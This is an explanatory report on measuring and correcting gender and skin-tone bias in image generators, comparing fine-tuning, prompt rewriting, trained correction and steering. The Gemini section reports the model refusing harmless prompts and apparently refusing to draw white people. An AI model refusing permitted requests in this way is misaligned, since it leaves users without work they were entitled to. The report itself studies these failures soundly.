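Training heavily on the same images can make a generator copy them. In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 150 to 200 images for each of five countries and found that the usual method made it reproduce its training pictures. A generator that learned from 2,903 photographs of 100 women might draw those same women repeatedly.

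During fine-tuning, the model trains on the small set instead of the old data, so the small set needs to match the target mix. If the target is 38% women, every 1,000 pictures of doctors need to show 380 women and 620 men. Fine-tuning only on the new pictures of women teaches the model that doctors are women.

To find out how many images are enough, the developer can train separate copies of the model on balanced sets of increasing size. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) describes such a test, with sets of 300, 700, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 faces.

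### Runway's experiment

The central experiment on fine-tuning with diverse images comes from Runway, a company that makes AI tools for video and images. Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, worked as follows:

1. They combined 170 professions and 57 ethnicities with different genders, ages, clothes, locations and camera distances. The language model GPT-3.5 turned the combinations into about 89,000 detailed prompts, split almost evenly between women and men. Only 596 asked for a non-binary person.
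2. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) drew a picture for each prompt.
3. They fine-tuned two models on the pictures, SDXL itself and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each model had one version whose captions stated gender and ethnicity and one whose captions didn't.
4. They tested every version with 340 prompts that mentioned neither gender nor ethnicity, making ten images per prompt. BLIP-2, a model that can answer questions about images, labelled the people.

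| Model | Captions in fine-tuning | Women | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Before fine-tuning | 31% | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| | State gender and ethnicity | 47% | 57% | 12% | 32% |
| | Don't state them | 61% | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| SDXL | Before fine-tuning | 32% | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| | State gender and ethnicity | 31% | 85% | 2% | 14% |
| | Don't state them | 38% | 74% | 14% | 12% |

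The share of women in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images rose by 16 percentage points with one kind of caption and by 30 with the other. With about 3,400 images per version, random variation in image generation can't explain changes this large.

The change sounds larger in the paper's own summary, which gives the improvement as 97.7% for gender and 150% for skin tone. Those percentages measure how much two ratios increased. The ratio of women to men rose from 0.45 to 0.89, and the ratio of dark-skinned to light-skinned people rose from 0.22 to 0.55.

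When the captions didn't state gender, the model overshot and drew 61% women. The researchers always divided women by men, so this version got a ratio of 1.57, above their pass mark of 0.8. Dividing the smaller share by the larger gives 0.64, which fails. An acceptance test therefore needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

Only half the prompts for the training pictures asked for women, so it is unclear why the model generated more women than men. Guidance may have exaggerated a slight lean towards women, but the experiment didn't test this.

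SDXL barely changed on gender, gaining six points when the captions left gender out and nothing when they stated it. One possible reason is that SDXL learned from its own images, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from a stronger model's images. Esposito and colleagues do not identify the cause.

Both models shifted more on gender when the captions didn't mention it, as the findings on captions in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* would suggest. If captions that state gender give too few women and captions that omit it give too many, a developer might get a result in between by mixing the two, though nobody has tried this in this experiment.

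Dark skin in Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed the opposite pattern: its share rose only when the captions named an ethnicity. However, the skin-tone labels are too unreliable to support a strong conclusion about that difference.

### Changing only the mix of skin tones

Esposito and colleagues also ran a smaller test that is more informative about cause and effect. They used BLIP-2 to sort their pictures by skin tone, then fine-tuned separate copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on different selections of them, using captions that didn't mention ethnicity or gender.

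| Fine-tuning images | Light skin in the output | Medium skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| 11,900, all light | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| 11,900, all medium | 66% | 32% | 1% |
| 11,900, all dark | 13% | 6% | 81% |
| 35,600, equal shares | 39% | 26% | 34% |

The copies started from the same model, so the selection of images is the obvious explanation for their differences. The light-only copy serves as a control, showing that fine-tuning on generated pictures doesn't by itself produce more dark-skinned people. The dark-only copy shows that training on the missing group alone replaces the stereotype with another narrow default.

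Training on the 35,600 balanced images raised the share of dark-skinned people to 34%, while training on all 89,000 images, with the same kind of captions, had left it at 18%. The prompts for the full set named a variety of ethnicities, but the people in the images weren't balanced in how they looked.

The newer model, SDXL, also changed a lot on skin tone when it was trained on the balanced images with plain captions. The share of dark-skinned people in its images rose from 8% to 41%. With captions that stated gender and ethnicity, the share reached only 15%. The paper has no matching figures for gender.

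The main weakness is the labelling. When the researchers checked 750 images by hand, they found that BLIP-2 had labelled gender correctly in 99.9% of them but skin tone in only 63.4%. They had asked it to choose between "light", "medium" and "black", which mixes a word for race with words for skin tone. BLIP-2 sorted the training images and also labelled the results, so a consistent mistake would affect both.

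The same software labelled the pictures before and after, so labelling errors can't account for the rise from 18% to 81%. But the errors do make smaller figures, such as the 26% with medium skin, hard to trust.

The other weakness is that the training images were generated by SDXL rather than photographed. The model learned what a dark-skinned surgeon looks like from those images, along with any stereotypes of clothing and setting they contained. Some results looked waxy, and in others the features of one thing bled into another. The experiment shows that the mix of training images matters, but it doesn't show how well a collection of real photographs would work.

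In an earlier study, *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) did use photographs. They trained an older type of generator that draws only faces and takes no prompt, so captions couldn't affect the result. They made three training sets of 12,000 photographs, in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the people were Black and the rest white. People then labelled a sample of each model's output, and in all three cases the racial mix matched that of the training set within sampling error.

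A setting called truncation could spoil that match. Like guidance, it makes pictures look better but less varied. One model was trained on a popular collection of faces, 4% of them Black, and strong truncation reduced the share of Black faces in its output to zero. So even when the training data is right, a developer's choice of settings can remove a small group from the pictures.

### When the user asks for a skin tone or a culture

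Two other projects trained on varied images but aimed at something slightly different: drawing what the user asks for correctly.

For *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) assembled 7,299 images covering six skin tones. Of these, 1,790 were photographs and 5,509 were generated with FLUX.1-dev. Six people labelled the images, and an image stayed in the set only if at least four agreed on its label. Lu then fine-tuned SDXL with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

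SDXL produced the requested skin tone in 61.1% of 1,200 test images before fine-tuning and 64.8% afterwards, a gain of 44 images. If the two sets of images were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from just below zero to about 7.5 percentage points. Both sets appear to use the same prompts, which would narrow the interval, but the improvement is small either way. The test doesn't show what SDXL produces when the prompt doesn't specify a skin tone.

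If SDXL gets a requested skin tone wrong in four out of ten pictures, many of the 89,000 training pictures in Runway's experiment may not have matched their prompts. A developer who generates training images therefore has to count the people who appear in the images rather than rely on the prompts.

Liu and colleagues worked on culture. At least five people with long experience of living in each of China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria chose 20 to 30 images each and wrote the captions. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these pictures with three additions to the usual method:

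- To stop the model copying its training pictures, they also trained it to give similar results for simpler captions.
- They compared generated and real pictures by their content, such as the objects in them, rather than by small details such as exact colours.
- They used the original model's own pictures of each country as examples to move away from.

In a survey, 51 people from the five countries ranked pictures from the original model and three fine-tuned versions from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). On offensiveness, the original model's average rank was 3.07 and the full method's was 1.78. The results for stereotypes and cultural accuracy were similar.

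A few hundred carefully chosen pictures can improve how a model draws a named country. The survey can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the training method, because it didn't include a model trained the same way on ordinary web images. It also doesn't establish whether the improvement extends to prompts that name no country, such as "a doctor". Liu and colleagues show some more varied results for "a photo of a person", but they describe variety under general prompts as a separate goal.

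### One vendor or several

None of these experiments compared a model trained on one vendor's images with the same model trained on several vendors' images, so the evidence for adding vendors is indirect. Runway's composition test suggests that who appears in the images matters more than how many companies supplied them, so a balanced set from one vendor would probably work better than a skewed set from five.

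A developer could test this by adding a third copy of the model to the two-vendor comparison and training it on images drawn half from each vendor. All three training sets should have the same share of women, so that any difference in the results comes from something else in the pictures, such as ages, settings and types of face.

### The before-and-after test

The developer should set the test's prompts, random seeds, guidance strength, labelling method, target and pass mark before training starts. Otherwise it is too easy to keep adjusting the test until the new model passes.

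Suppose 8 of the original model's 200 pictures of doctors show women, and 86 of the new model's 200 do. The share rose from 4% to 43%, a gain of 39 points. The margin-of-error formula for comparing generated images with training images also applies here and gives 7.4 points, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 32 to 46 points. The whole interval is well above zero, so the model has clearly changed.

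Two hundred images are enough to detect a big improvement, but not to tell whether the model has slightly overshot the target. The interval for the new share alone runs from about 36% to 50%, so the result is consistent with a target of 38%. If the developer made 1,000 images and again got 43%, the interval would be 40% to 46%, which would indicate a slight overshoot.

The developer should also check each prompt separately. A model that draws women in 80% of images for "a doctor at work" and 6% for "a portrait of a doctor" would average 43% across the two, even though both rates are wrong.

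Two more training runs make the result easier to interpret. First, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the original model on old images, using as many as there were new ones. If that copy draws 10% women, six points of the gain came from fine-tuning itself and about 33 from the new pictures. Second, the developer repeats the real training with a different random seed, because the interval covers chance variation in generating the images but not in training the model. Friedrich and colleagues repeated some of their large runs and got results within 0.4 points, but short fine-tuning runs on small sets may vary more.

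### Occupations missing from the new images

If the model has learned something general about who does which job, its images of occupations that weren't in the new training images should improve too. Runway's paper doesn't report a test of this. It used 340 test prompts, exactly twice the number of professions in its training images, so the test may have covered only those professions.

The developer can leave several occupations out of the new images on purpose. These results are hypothetical:

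| Occupation | In the new images? | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | 4% | 43% |
| Surgeon | Yes | 2% | 24% |
| Dentist | No | 6% | 21% |
| Electrician | No | 1% | 2% |
| Nurse | No | 93% | 99% |

The correction partly carried over to dentists, who look much like doctors in pictures, but not to electricians. The share of women in images of nurses rose further from the real figure of about 87%, which suggests that the model now draws more women in medical settings. The next collection should include electricians and more men as nurses.

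Unfamiliar wording can bring the skew back even for familiar jobs. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* reports a test of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned with a fairness objective. Men appeared in 49% of its pictures when the prompts came from a standard list written by people, 59% when a language model wrote the prompts, and 76% when software steered the language model towards prompts that produced pictures of men.

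The software chose those last prompts for their skew, so 76% isn't what an ordinary user would see. The 59% is more worrying, since nobody had steered those prompts towards men. Descriptive words can also skew images of doctors towards women. The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 85% women when the prompt described a doctor with compassionate eyes and a warm smile. A final test should therefore include prompts written by real users, or at least some that the developer hasn't used while adjusting the model.

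### Prompts that specify gender

A corrected model still has to follow instructions. If a user asks for "a male doctor" and gets a woman, the correction has introduced a new fault. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that four generators drew the requested gender in 97% to 100% of images, so a corrected model that does so in only 90% has become worse at following instructions.

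An image can show the right gender and still be stereotyped. Chakraborty and colleagues asked four generators for a man and a woman in each of 20 occupations, using the same starting noise for both. The men were more often doing the job, looking at their work and holding the right tools. The women were more often idle or posing for the camera, and they smiled more. All four generators showed this gap, and in three of them it was larger for jobs that few women do.

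To separate the effect of the job from the effect of gender alone, the researchers subtracted the gap in plain portraits:

role-specific gap = gap with the occupation − gap without it

Suppose 60% of women doctors and 25% of men doctors pose for the camera, a gap of 35 points. Suppose also that when the prompt names no occupation, 90% of women and 85% of men pose, a gap of five points. Naming the job then accounts for the other 30 points. The researchers found gaps in activity and head position only when the prompt named a job.

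A developer can run the same comparison for doctors before and after training. If the share of women reaches 43% but the gap in posing stays at 30 points, the new photographs probably have the same fault, or the model is reproducing poses it learned from the old ones. A result from another generator may not apply, because the four generators agreed only weakly on which occupations had the largest gaps.

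Requests for skin tone need a similar check. Lu found that FLUX.1-dev tended to draw deeper skin when a prompt for pale skin also mentioned braided hair. Prompts for pale skin that mentioned snow or night-time succeeded in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 49 of 200 overall. If the 40 are part of the 200, only 16 of the other 160 succeeded. A developer should therefore ask for dark-skinned doctors with many hairstyles, in both bright and dim clinics.

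### Image quality for each group

A model may draw the newly added group less well, with distorted hands or faces that all look alike. An overall quality score can hide this. In Runway's experiment, people preferred the faces from one fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to those from the original 64.1% of the time, and found its pictures more realistic 55.1% of the time. The paper doesn't break these figures down by gender or skin tone.

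Maluleke and colleagues compared groups by pooling faces from their three models and asking people which of two faces looked more likely to be fake. None of the ten best-rated white faces came from the model trained on mostly Black faces, while the best-rated Black faces came disproportionately from that model. The differences almost disappeared among the top 500 faces of each group. So a group's share of the training images seems to affect the best pictures of that group more than the typical ones.

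The raters also compared pairs of real photographs, one of a Black person and one of a white person. They picked the white person's as the better image 55.2% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. Maluleke and colleagues couldn't tell whether this came from the raters or from worse photographs of Black people. A developer needs the same comparison as a baseline. If raters prefer the generated white doctors 60% of the time and the photographs of real ones 55% of the time, only the difference of about five points is evidence of bias in the generator.

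Automatic scores can be misleading here too. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the original model did best on CLIP Score, a common measure of how well pictures match their prompts, but the raters from the five countries ranked it last. Raters from the group being pictured are a better guide than automatic scores.

### Age and other traits

Correcting one trait can skew another. If most of the women doctors in the new images are in their twenties, the model will draw more women but also make its doctors younger. The developer should compare age, skin tone, disability and setting in images generated before and after training, separately for women and men.

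Age deserves particular attention. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the women looked younger than the men in 79 of 80 combinations of occupation and generator. The average gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years, and in three of the four generators it was wider for better-paid jobs. The gap also appeared in the plain portraits. A developer whose generator initially produces almost no images of women doctors will hardly notice the gap, and may first see it after the correction.

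Combinations of traits are harder to check because the numbers are small. If 86 of the 200 doctors are women and 20% of the doctors have dark skin, about 17 should be dark-skinned women. Finding only 5 would be a clear warning, but finding 13 could be chance. Generating more images is the quickest way to get a firmer answer.

The skin-tone labels need a separate check because BLIP-2 did so badly. Lu tested five newer models that can describe images. They chose the right one of six skin tones only 40% to 49% of the time and tended to choose too light a tone. A small classifier trained on Lu's images got 74% right and was rarely off by more than one step. It got only 31% right on a different collection, although that collection defines its six types differently. Until software improves, people should label at least a sample of the images.

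### After the next round of tuning

Developers seldom release the same model that passed the test. They often tune it further to make its pictures more attractive, speed it up or give it a particular style, and preference tuning can bring back a skew.

Friedrich and colleagues saw a related effect with unsafe images. They fine-tuned their models on a small set of attractive pictures that four safety classifiers had all labelled safe. For the model originally trained on no unsafe images, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It remained safer than the others, but its lead over the model trained on the most unsafe images shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. If the same happens with gender, later fine-tuning on images with nothing wrong in them could undo part of the correction.

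The fine-tuning method may affect how much of an earlier correction survives. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to reduce gender stereotypes in six professions, then fine-tuned it in four ways. DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures, disturbed the correction least, changing the gender ratio by 0.057 on average. LoRA also preserved more of the correction than retraining all the model's weights did. These corrections were direct edits to the model, so one made by training on new images might be more or less durable.

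The safest course is to repeat the 200-image test, with the same prompts, seeds and settings, after every round of tuning and again on the finished product. If the share of women falls from 43% to 25%, the developer can add some of the diverse images to that round's tuning set and repeat the round, which costs far less than collecting more photographs.

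## Fixes that need no new images

Developers can also change who appears in generated images without collecting any photographs. They can rewrite the user's prompt, train the model towards a chosen mix of people, or steer each image while the model generates it. These methods are usually quicker and cheaper than collecting photographs, but they depend on what the model can already generate.

### Rewriting the prompt

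In the simplest form of prompt rewriting, software detects prompts that describe a person without specifying a gender. It then adds a gender, chosen at random in the target proportions. With a target of 38% women, "a photo of a doctor" becomes "a photo of a female doctor" for about 38% of requests and "a photo of a male doctor" for the rest.

A developer might prefer to add only the missing group and leave other prompts alone. If the model draws a share p of women by default, and the software adds "female" to a fraction f of prompts, the final share is:

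f + (1 − f) × p

Adding "female" to 38% of prompts would then overshoot. If p is 10%, the result is 44% women. To get 38%, the software should add it to only about 31% of prompts.

This works well for gender because generators nearly always draw the gender a prompt asks for. It works less well for skin tone, which Stable Diffusion XL got right only 61% of the time in Lu's test.

OpenAI made an early system-level correction of this kind in July 2022, when it changed how DALL·E 2 handled prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. If that means the share of users who said so rose twelvefold, it was at most about 8% before the change. The twelvefold figure doesn't measure how close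 the new mix of people came to any target.

Later instructions were more specific. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes instructions that the researcher Derek Leben extracted from GPT-4 in December 2023. These required the language model to state each person's gender and ancestry in its image descriptions, and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". The rule no longer appeared in the instructions a month later.

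Rewriting prompts can annoy people who know what they want. In January 2024, a developer asked DALL·E 3 for a child named Kate cooking with friends, and the rewritten prompt made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. Popular AI also cites a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 on that task, though the figure covers all rewriting, not just changes to who appears.

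A service can reduce the annoyance by showing what it changed in the prompt. One of OpenAI's APIs returns the rewritten prompt in a field named "revised_prompt", so developers can at least see whether the rewrite added a gender or an ethnicity.

### Why Adobe adjusts Firefly's output

Adobe's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* recommends applying details of a country or culture to prompts. A team assigns each region a distribution of race or skin tone, so that a plain prompt such as "woman" returns people representative of the user's location. The account is undated and partly phrased as advice to other teams, so it doesn't establish exactly how Adobe's Firefly works now.

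Adobe trained Firefly largely on licensed images but still found an adjustment necessary. A licence to use photographs doesn't ensure that enough of them show women as doctors. Adobe warns that a model may at first return only white people or follow stereotypes about professions.

Another reason to adjust the output is that Adobe wants the mix of people shown for "doctor" to vary by region. Even a perfectly balanced library gives a model only one default mix, so the same plain prompt can't produce different people in Japan and Brazil unless the system also knows where the user is.

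The user's location may not match what the picture should show. Someone in Tokyo may be illustrating an article about a hospital in Lagos. Popular AI reported that a Firefly user complained in September 2025 of unwanted demographic mixtures in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but this kind of failure is to be expected when an automatic adjustment overrides a prompt.

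### What went wrong with Gemini

Google had a much more public failure. It added a new image generator to its Gemini app in early February 2024 and stopped it from making pictures of people about three weeks later, a pause that *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported on 22 February. Users had posted images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini had apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024).

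Google apologised the next day in a post by its senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes he gave:

- Google had tried to make Gemini show a range of people, but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
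- The model had become "way more cautious" than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

Raghavan said that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group. His explanation is plausible, since a rule that suits "a doctor" gives absurd results for "a Viking" if nothing checks whether the prompt is historical. The refusals were a separate fault that a better check wouldn't have fixed.

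The pause covered all pictures of people, so a fault with historical figures also stopped users from generating images of doctors. Developers who add such a rule should be able to switch it off without pausing all pictures of people. They should also test the rule on historical prompts before release, as OpenAI later did with "the founding fathers".

### Asking for diversity

Users can ask for varied people in their prompts. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with five generators and five occupations, which didn't include doctors. For each occupation, the researchers made ten images with a plain prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and ten with explicit instructions to show diversity. The table gives the share of women with each type of prompt for three of the occupations.

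| Model | CEO | Software engineer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70% → 100% | 60% → 100% | 30% → 29% |
| Imagen 4.0 | 50% → 90% | 0% → 90% | 100% → 40% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% → 33% | 0% → 43% | 100% → 100% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% → 60% | 0% → 30% | 100% → 100% |
| Grok-2 Image | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Some results became more varied, such as the software engineers from FLUX.1-dev, while others barely changed. Grok-2 Image's CEOs and engineers went from all male to all female. Race followed a similar pattern. Imagen's CEOs went from all white to none white, and the nurses from Stable Diffusion XL Turbo went from all white to all Black.

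With ten images per cell, many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but a move from 0% to 100% can't be. A result of 0% is compatible with a true share of up to about 28%.

The overcorrection may come from asking for diversity in a picture of one person. The generator has no record of its earlier pictures, so it may produce the same "diverse" person every time. Some models may also interpret "diverse" as a request for women and people who aren't white, since three models added no men to the pictures of nurses.

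Someone who needs ten pictures of doctors will get a more predictable result by writing "a female doctor" in four prompts and "a male doctor" in six. Nizam and Davis's system automates this by writing a separate prompt for each group.

### Changing the hidden instructions

Many newer generators use a language model to read the user's prompt. The model follows a system prompt, a set of built-in instructions that users normally don't see. Park, An and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* that these instructions can introduce a skew before the system starts generating the image.

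One study tested eight generators on 1,024 prompts, from bare occupations to long descriptions, and made ten images per prompt. The four generators with a language model produced images that were more skewed on average than those from the four without one, although they also followed prompts better. These were different models with different training data, so the comparison can't show that the language model was the cause.

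A test within the same systems is more informative. The language model turned its internal version of a neutral prompt back into text. The text often mentioned gender, but did so much less without the system prompt. The traits in the text matched those in the finished picture 64% of the time.

Removing the system prompt hardly changed the images, however. The researchers' alternative, FairPro, replaces it with a new one for each request:

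1. The language model reads the user's prompt and lists the stereotypes it might fall back on.
2. It writes a system prompt that keeps whatever the user specified and varies the rest.
3. It reads the user's prompt again under those new instructions, and the image model draws the result.

For "a female data engineer", FairPro should keep the gender and vary age, ethnicity and appearance.

The skew score runs from 0, for equal shares, to 1, for everyone in the same group. FairPro lowered the gender score from 0.925 to 0.816 on the generator Qwen-Image and from 0.906 to 0.771 on another, SANA1.5. Ethnicity scores fell by similar amounts, but age scores hardly changed. With FairPro, Qwen-Image needed 5% more computing and SANA1.5 needed 23% more.

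The images are still strongly skewed toward one gender. The study used three gender categories, so under the usual formula for this score, an equal split between women and men alone would score 0.5. If that formula applies and the images show only women and men, Qwen-Image went from roughly 95% of one gender to 87%.

Simpler instructions did worse. For prompts that named only an occupation, a fixed instruction to be fair raised the overall score slightly on both generators, from 0.859 to 0.880 and from 0.857 to 0.872. Having the language model rewrite the user's prompt also made little difference. It turned "A doctor" into "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which leaves the doctor's gender open. We can infer little from this about rewriting that adds "female" or "male" in chosen proportions.

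### Training towards a chosen mix

Fine-tuning on new pictures changes the output indirectly, through the examples a model sees. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the mix of people in its own output instead:

1. The model draws a batch of 24 or more pictures from a prompt such as "a photo of the face of a doctor, a person".
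2. A classifier estimates the gender or race of each face.
3. Software works out which pictures would have to change for the batch to match the target, choosing the smallest set of changes.
4. Training adjusts the model to make those changes, with penalties for altering the rest of the picture or making faces look unreal.

The quantity that training reduces is a weighted sum:

total loss = distance from the target + λ₁ × change to the picture + λ₂ × unreal faces

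The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly each penalty counts. Each picture takes about 20 denoising steps, and the correction became unstable when passed back through all of them. The researchers solved this by treating each step as independent when calculating the correction.

They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. Their bias score is the gap between two groups' shares, averaged over all pairs of groups, so 84% men and 16% women would score 0.68.

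| Version | Gender bias | Race bias |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Trained on gender | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Trained on race | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Trained on both | 0.16 | 0.09 |

A gender score of 0.23 corresponds to a split of about 62 to 38. Some of that imbalance is noise, because even a balanced model would score about 0.10 by chance with the 60 images per occupation used to measure gender.

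Correcting race alone left gender slightly worse, so the developer has to correct for every trait that matters. Training on gender and race also made age worse, cutting the share of people who appeared to be about 40 or older from 20% in the original model's pictures to 15%. When the researchers added a target of 25% older people, the share reached 24.8%, and the results for gender and race stayed about as good.

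The method corrects the model as soon as a training batch contains too many women. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of pictures has no such correction, and it pushed one version of Runway's model past balance to 61% women. The full method took 48 hours on eight A100 processors. Training only five extra word-like tokens placed before the prompt worked almost as well for gender, with a score of 0.24.

The correction also worked on some prompts that were very different from the training prompts. For "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", gender bias fell from 0.80 to 0.23. A prompt for a painting of a woman still produced women, although the version trained on both traits added Asian women but not Black or Indian women.

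The method's success depends on the classifier. When the researchers trained the image-making network instead of the text encoder, the classifier labeled some pictures as one gender when a person would see the other. The researchers also noticed some rougher skin textures and, after training on many kinds of prompt at once, more faces that blended male and female features, so people should check a sample of the results. The method still relies on photographs of real people, since the researchers trained the classifiers on existing face collections.

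*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a related approach tried at Pinterest. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and trains it to produce more of what scores well. Stable Diffusion 2 generated 16 pictures per prompt, and the score was highest when four fell into each of four skin-tone groups. The prompts came from captions of 240 million Pinterest images, after the researchers had removed captions that mentioned race or ethnicity.

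Across 100 occupations, the distance from equal shares of each skin tone fell from 0.556 to 0.453, on a scale where images showing only one skin tone would score 0.866. The result is still far from even, since a mix of 63%, 20%, 10% and 7% would score about 0.45. All the paper's experiments used 128 A100 processors, which puts the method out of reach for most small developers.

When the researchers tuned the model by rewarding only pictures that people were likely to prefer, the skin-tone score worsened from 0.567 to 0.659. Rewarding preference, skin-tone variety and accurate composition together improved the score to 0.499 and kept most of the gain in preference. A developer who tunes for preference after correcting a skew should also reward the target mix in the same round.

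### Steering each picture

Steering leaves the model's weights alone and changes the numbers that represent the prompt. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) take the encoding of "female doctor" and subtract the encoding of "doctor". They do this for ten occupations and average the results to get a general direction for "female". To steer a new prompt, the software adds that direction to the prompt's encoding:

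new encoding = encoding of the prompt + α × direction

The number α sets the strength. A carpenter became a woman at about 0.75, while a nurse became a man only at about 1.5. Above 3, the people stopped looking like carpenters or nurses. For a set of pictures, the software picks a direction for each one at random, with odds that match the target proportions.

The researchers tested occupations that they hadn't used to calculate the directions, using 100 pictures of each and keeping α at 1.25. For mechanics from FLUX.1-dev, gender entropy rose from 0.08, equivalent to one woman among 100 mechanics, to 0.99, almost an even split. Steering race at the same time raised race entropy from 0.08 to 0.93. Other AI models' confidence scores for whether the pictures showed mechanics fell only slightly.

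The strength that suits one job may not suit another. With the same settings, FLUX.1-dev's images of nurses reached a gender entropy of only 0.68, which means about 18% showed the less common gender. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's images of flight attendants reached 0.53, or about 12%.

The method adds almost no computing time, since the software calculates the directions once and stores them. But it shifts the encoding of the whole prompt, and the researchers warn that this could make "a team of doctors" come out as all women or all men.

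A slower method checks the picture as it forms. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, start with quick previews, rank them by how male or female they look to CLIP, and assign half to each gender. During part of the denoising, the software then estimates what the finished picture will look like:

estimated picture = (noisy picture − σ × estimated noise) ÷ α

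This rearranges the earlier formula for a noisy image, so α here isn't the steering strength. CLIP compares the estimate with "a male person", "a female person" and the original prompt. If the picture is heading for the wrong gender, the software adjusts the prompt's encoding and continues. It makes these corrections between 10% and 50% of the way through, when the estimate is clear enough to judge but the picture can still change.

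For six occupations, including doctor, the gender imbalance in Stable Diffusion 2.1 fell from 0.85 to 0.26, and the race imbalance fell from 0.63 to 0.15. But each picture took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2 and used nearly three times as much graphics memory.

The researchers also compared methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Gender imbalance fell from 0.73 to 0.38 with Shen and colleagues' training, and to 0.09 with the researchers' own steering. The size of that lead may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers were testing their own method and used only six occupations. Neither method closed the gap in how well pictures of women and men matched the prompt, and Shen and colleagues' training widened it. Luo and colleagues, using different measures, found that existing debiasing methods had only a limited effect.

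### Choosing and combining methods

A hospital that uses a commercial generator may only be able to write the gender into each prompt. A developer who controls the model can also steer or train it towards a target, which makes sense if the model already draws women doctors well on request. If it draws them badly, or can't draw a combination such as an older dark-skinned woman performing surgery, collecting new images is the better choice.

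Developers can also use prompt rewriting as a stopgap while they collect images, but they have to recalculate the share of prompts to rewrite after retraining the model. Suppose the old model draws 10% women by default, and software raises this to 38% by adding "female" to 31% of prompts. If the retrained model draws 38% women on its own, the same rule would raise the share to 57%. The before-and-after test should therefore include runs with the rewriting on and off.

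The last row of the table uses the earlier estimate of about $87,000 for contributors to a collection of 2,903 usable images. Where the studies didn't test a point, the entry follows from how the method works.

| Method | Cost | Access needed | Traits covered | Effect on specific prompts | Visible to the user? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Very low | The prompt | Any that words can describe | Can override them without a good check | Only if the service shows the new prompt | Wrong people in historical scenes |
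| FairPro | 5% to 23% more computing | The built-in language model | Gender, ethnicity and appearance, but hardly age | Designed to keep stated traits | Usually not | Much of the skew remains |
| Shen and colleagues' training | 48 hours on eight processors | Model weights and a classifier | Any the classifier can label | Mostly kept in small tests | Only if the developer discloses it | Traits without a target drift |
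| Reinforcement learning | 128 processors | Model weights and a classifier | Skin tone in the test | Untested for stated skin tones | Only if the developer discloses it | Much of the skew remains |
| Embedding arithmetic | Almost none | The text encoder | Gender and race in the test | Needs a check for stated traits | Usually not | Everyone in a group looks alike |
| CLIP-guided denoising | About 12 times as long per picture | The whole generation process | Gender and race in the test | Needs a check for stated traits | Usually not | Too slow for a busy service |
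| Diverse collection | About $87,000 for contributors, plus fixed costs and training | Training data and model weights | Any that photographs can show, including roles and settings | Can improve how the model draws the people requested | Only if the developer discloses it | Overshooting, or new stereotypes from the new pictures |
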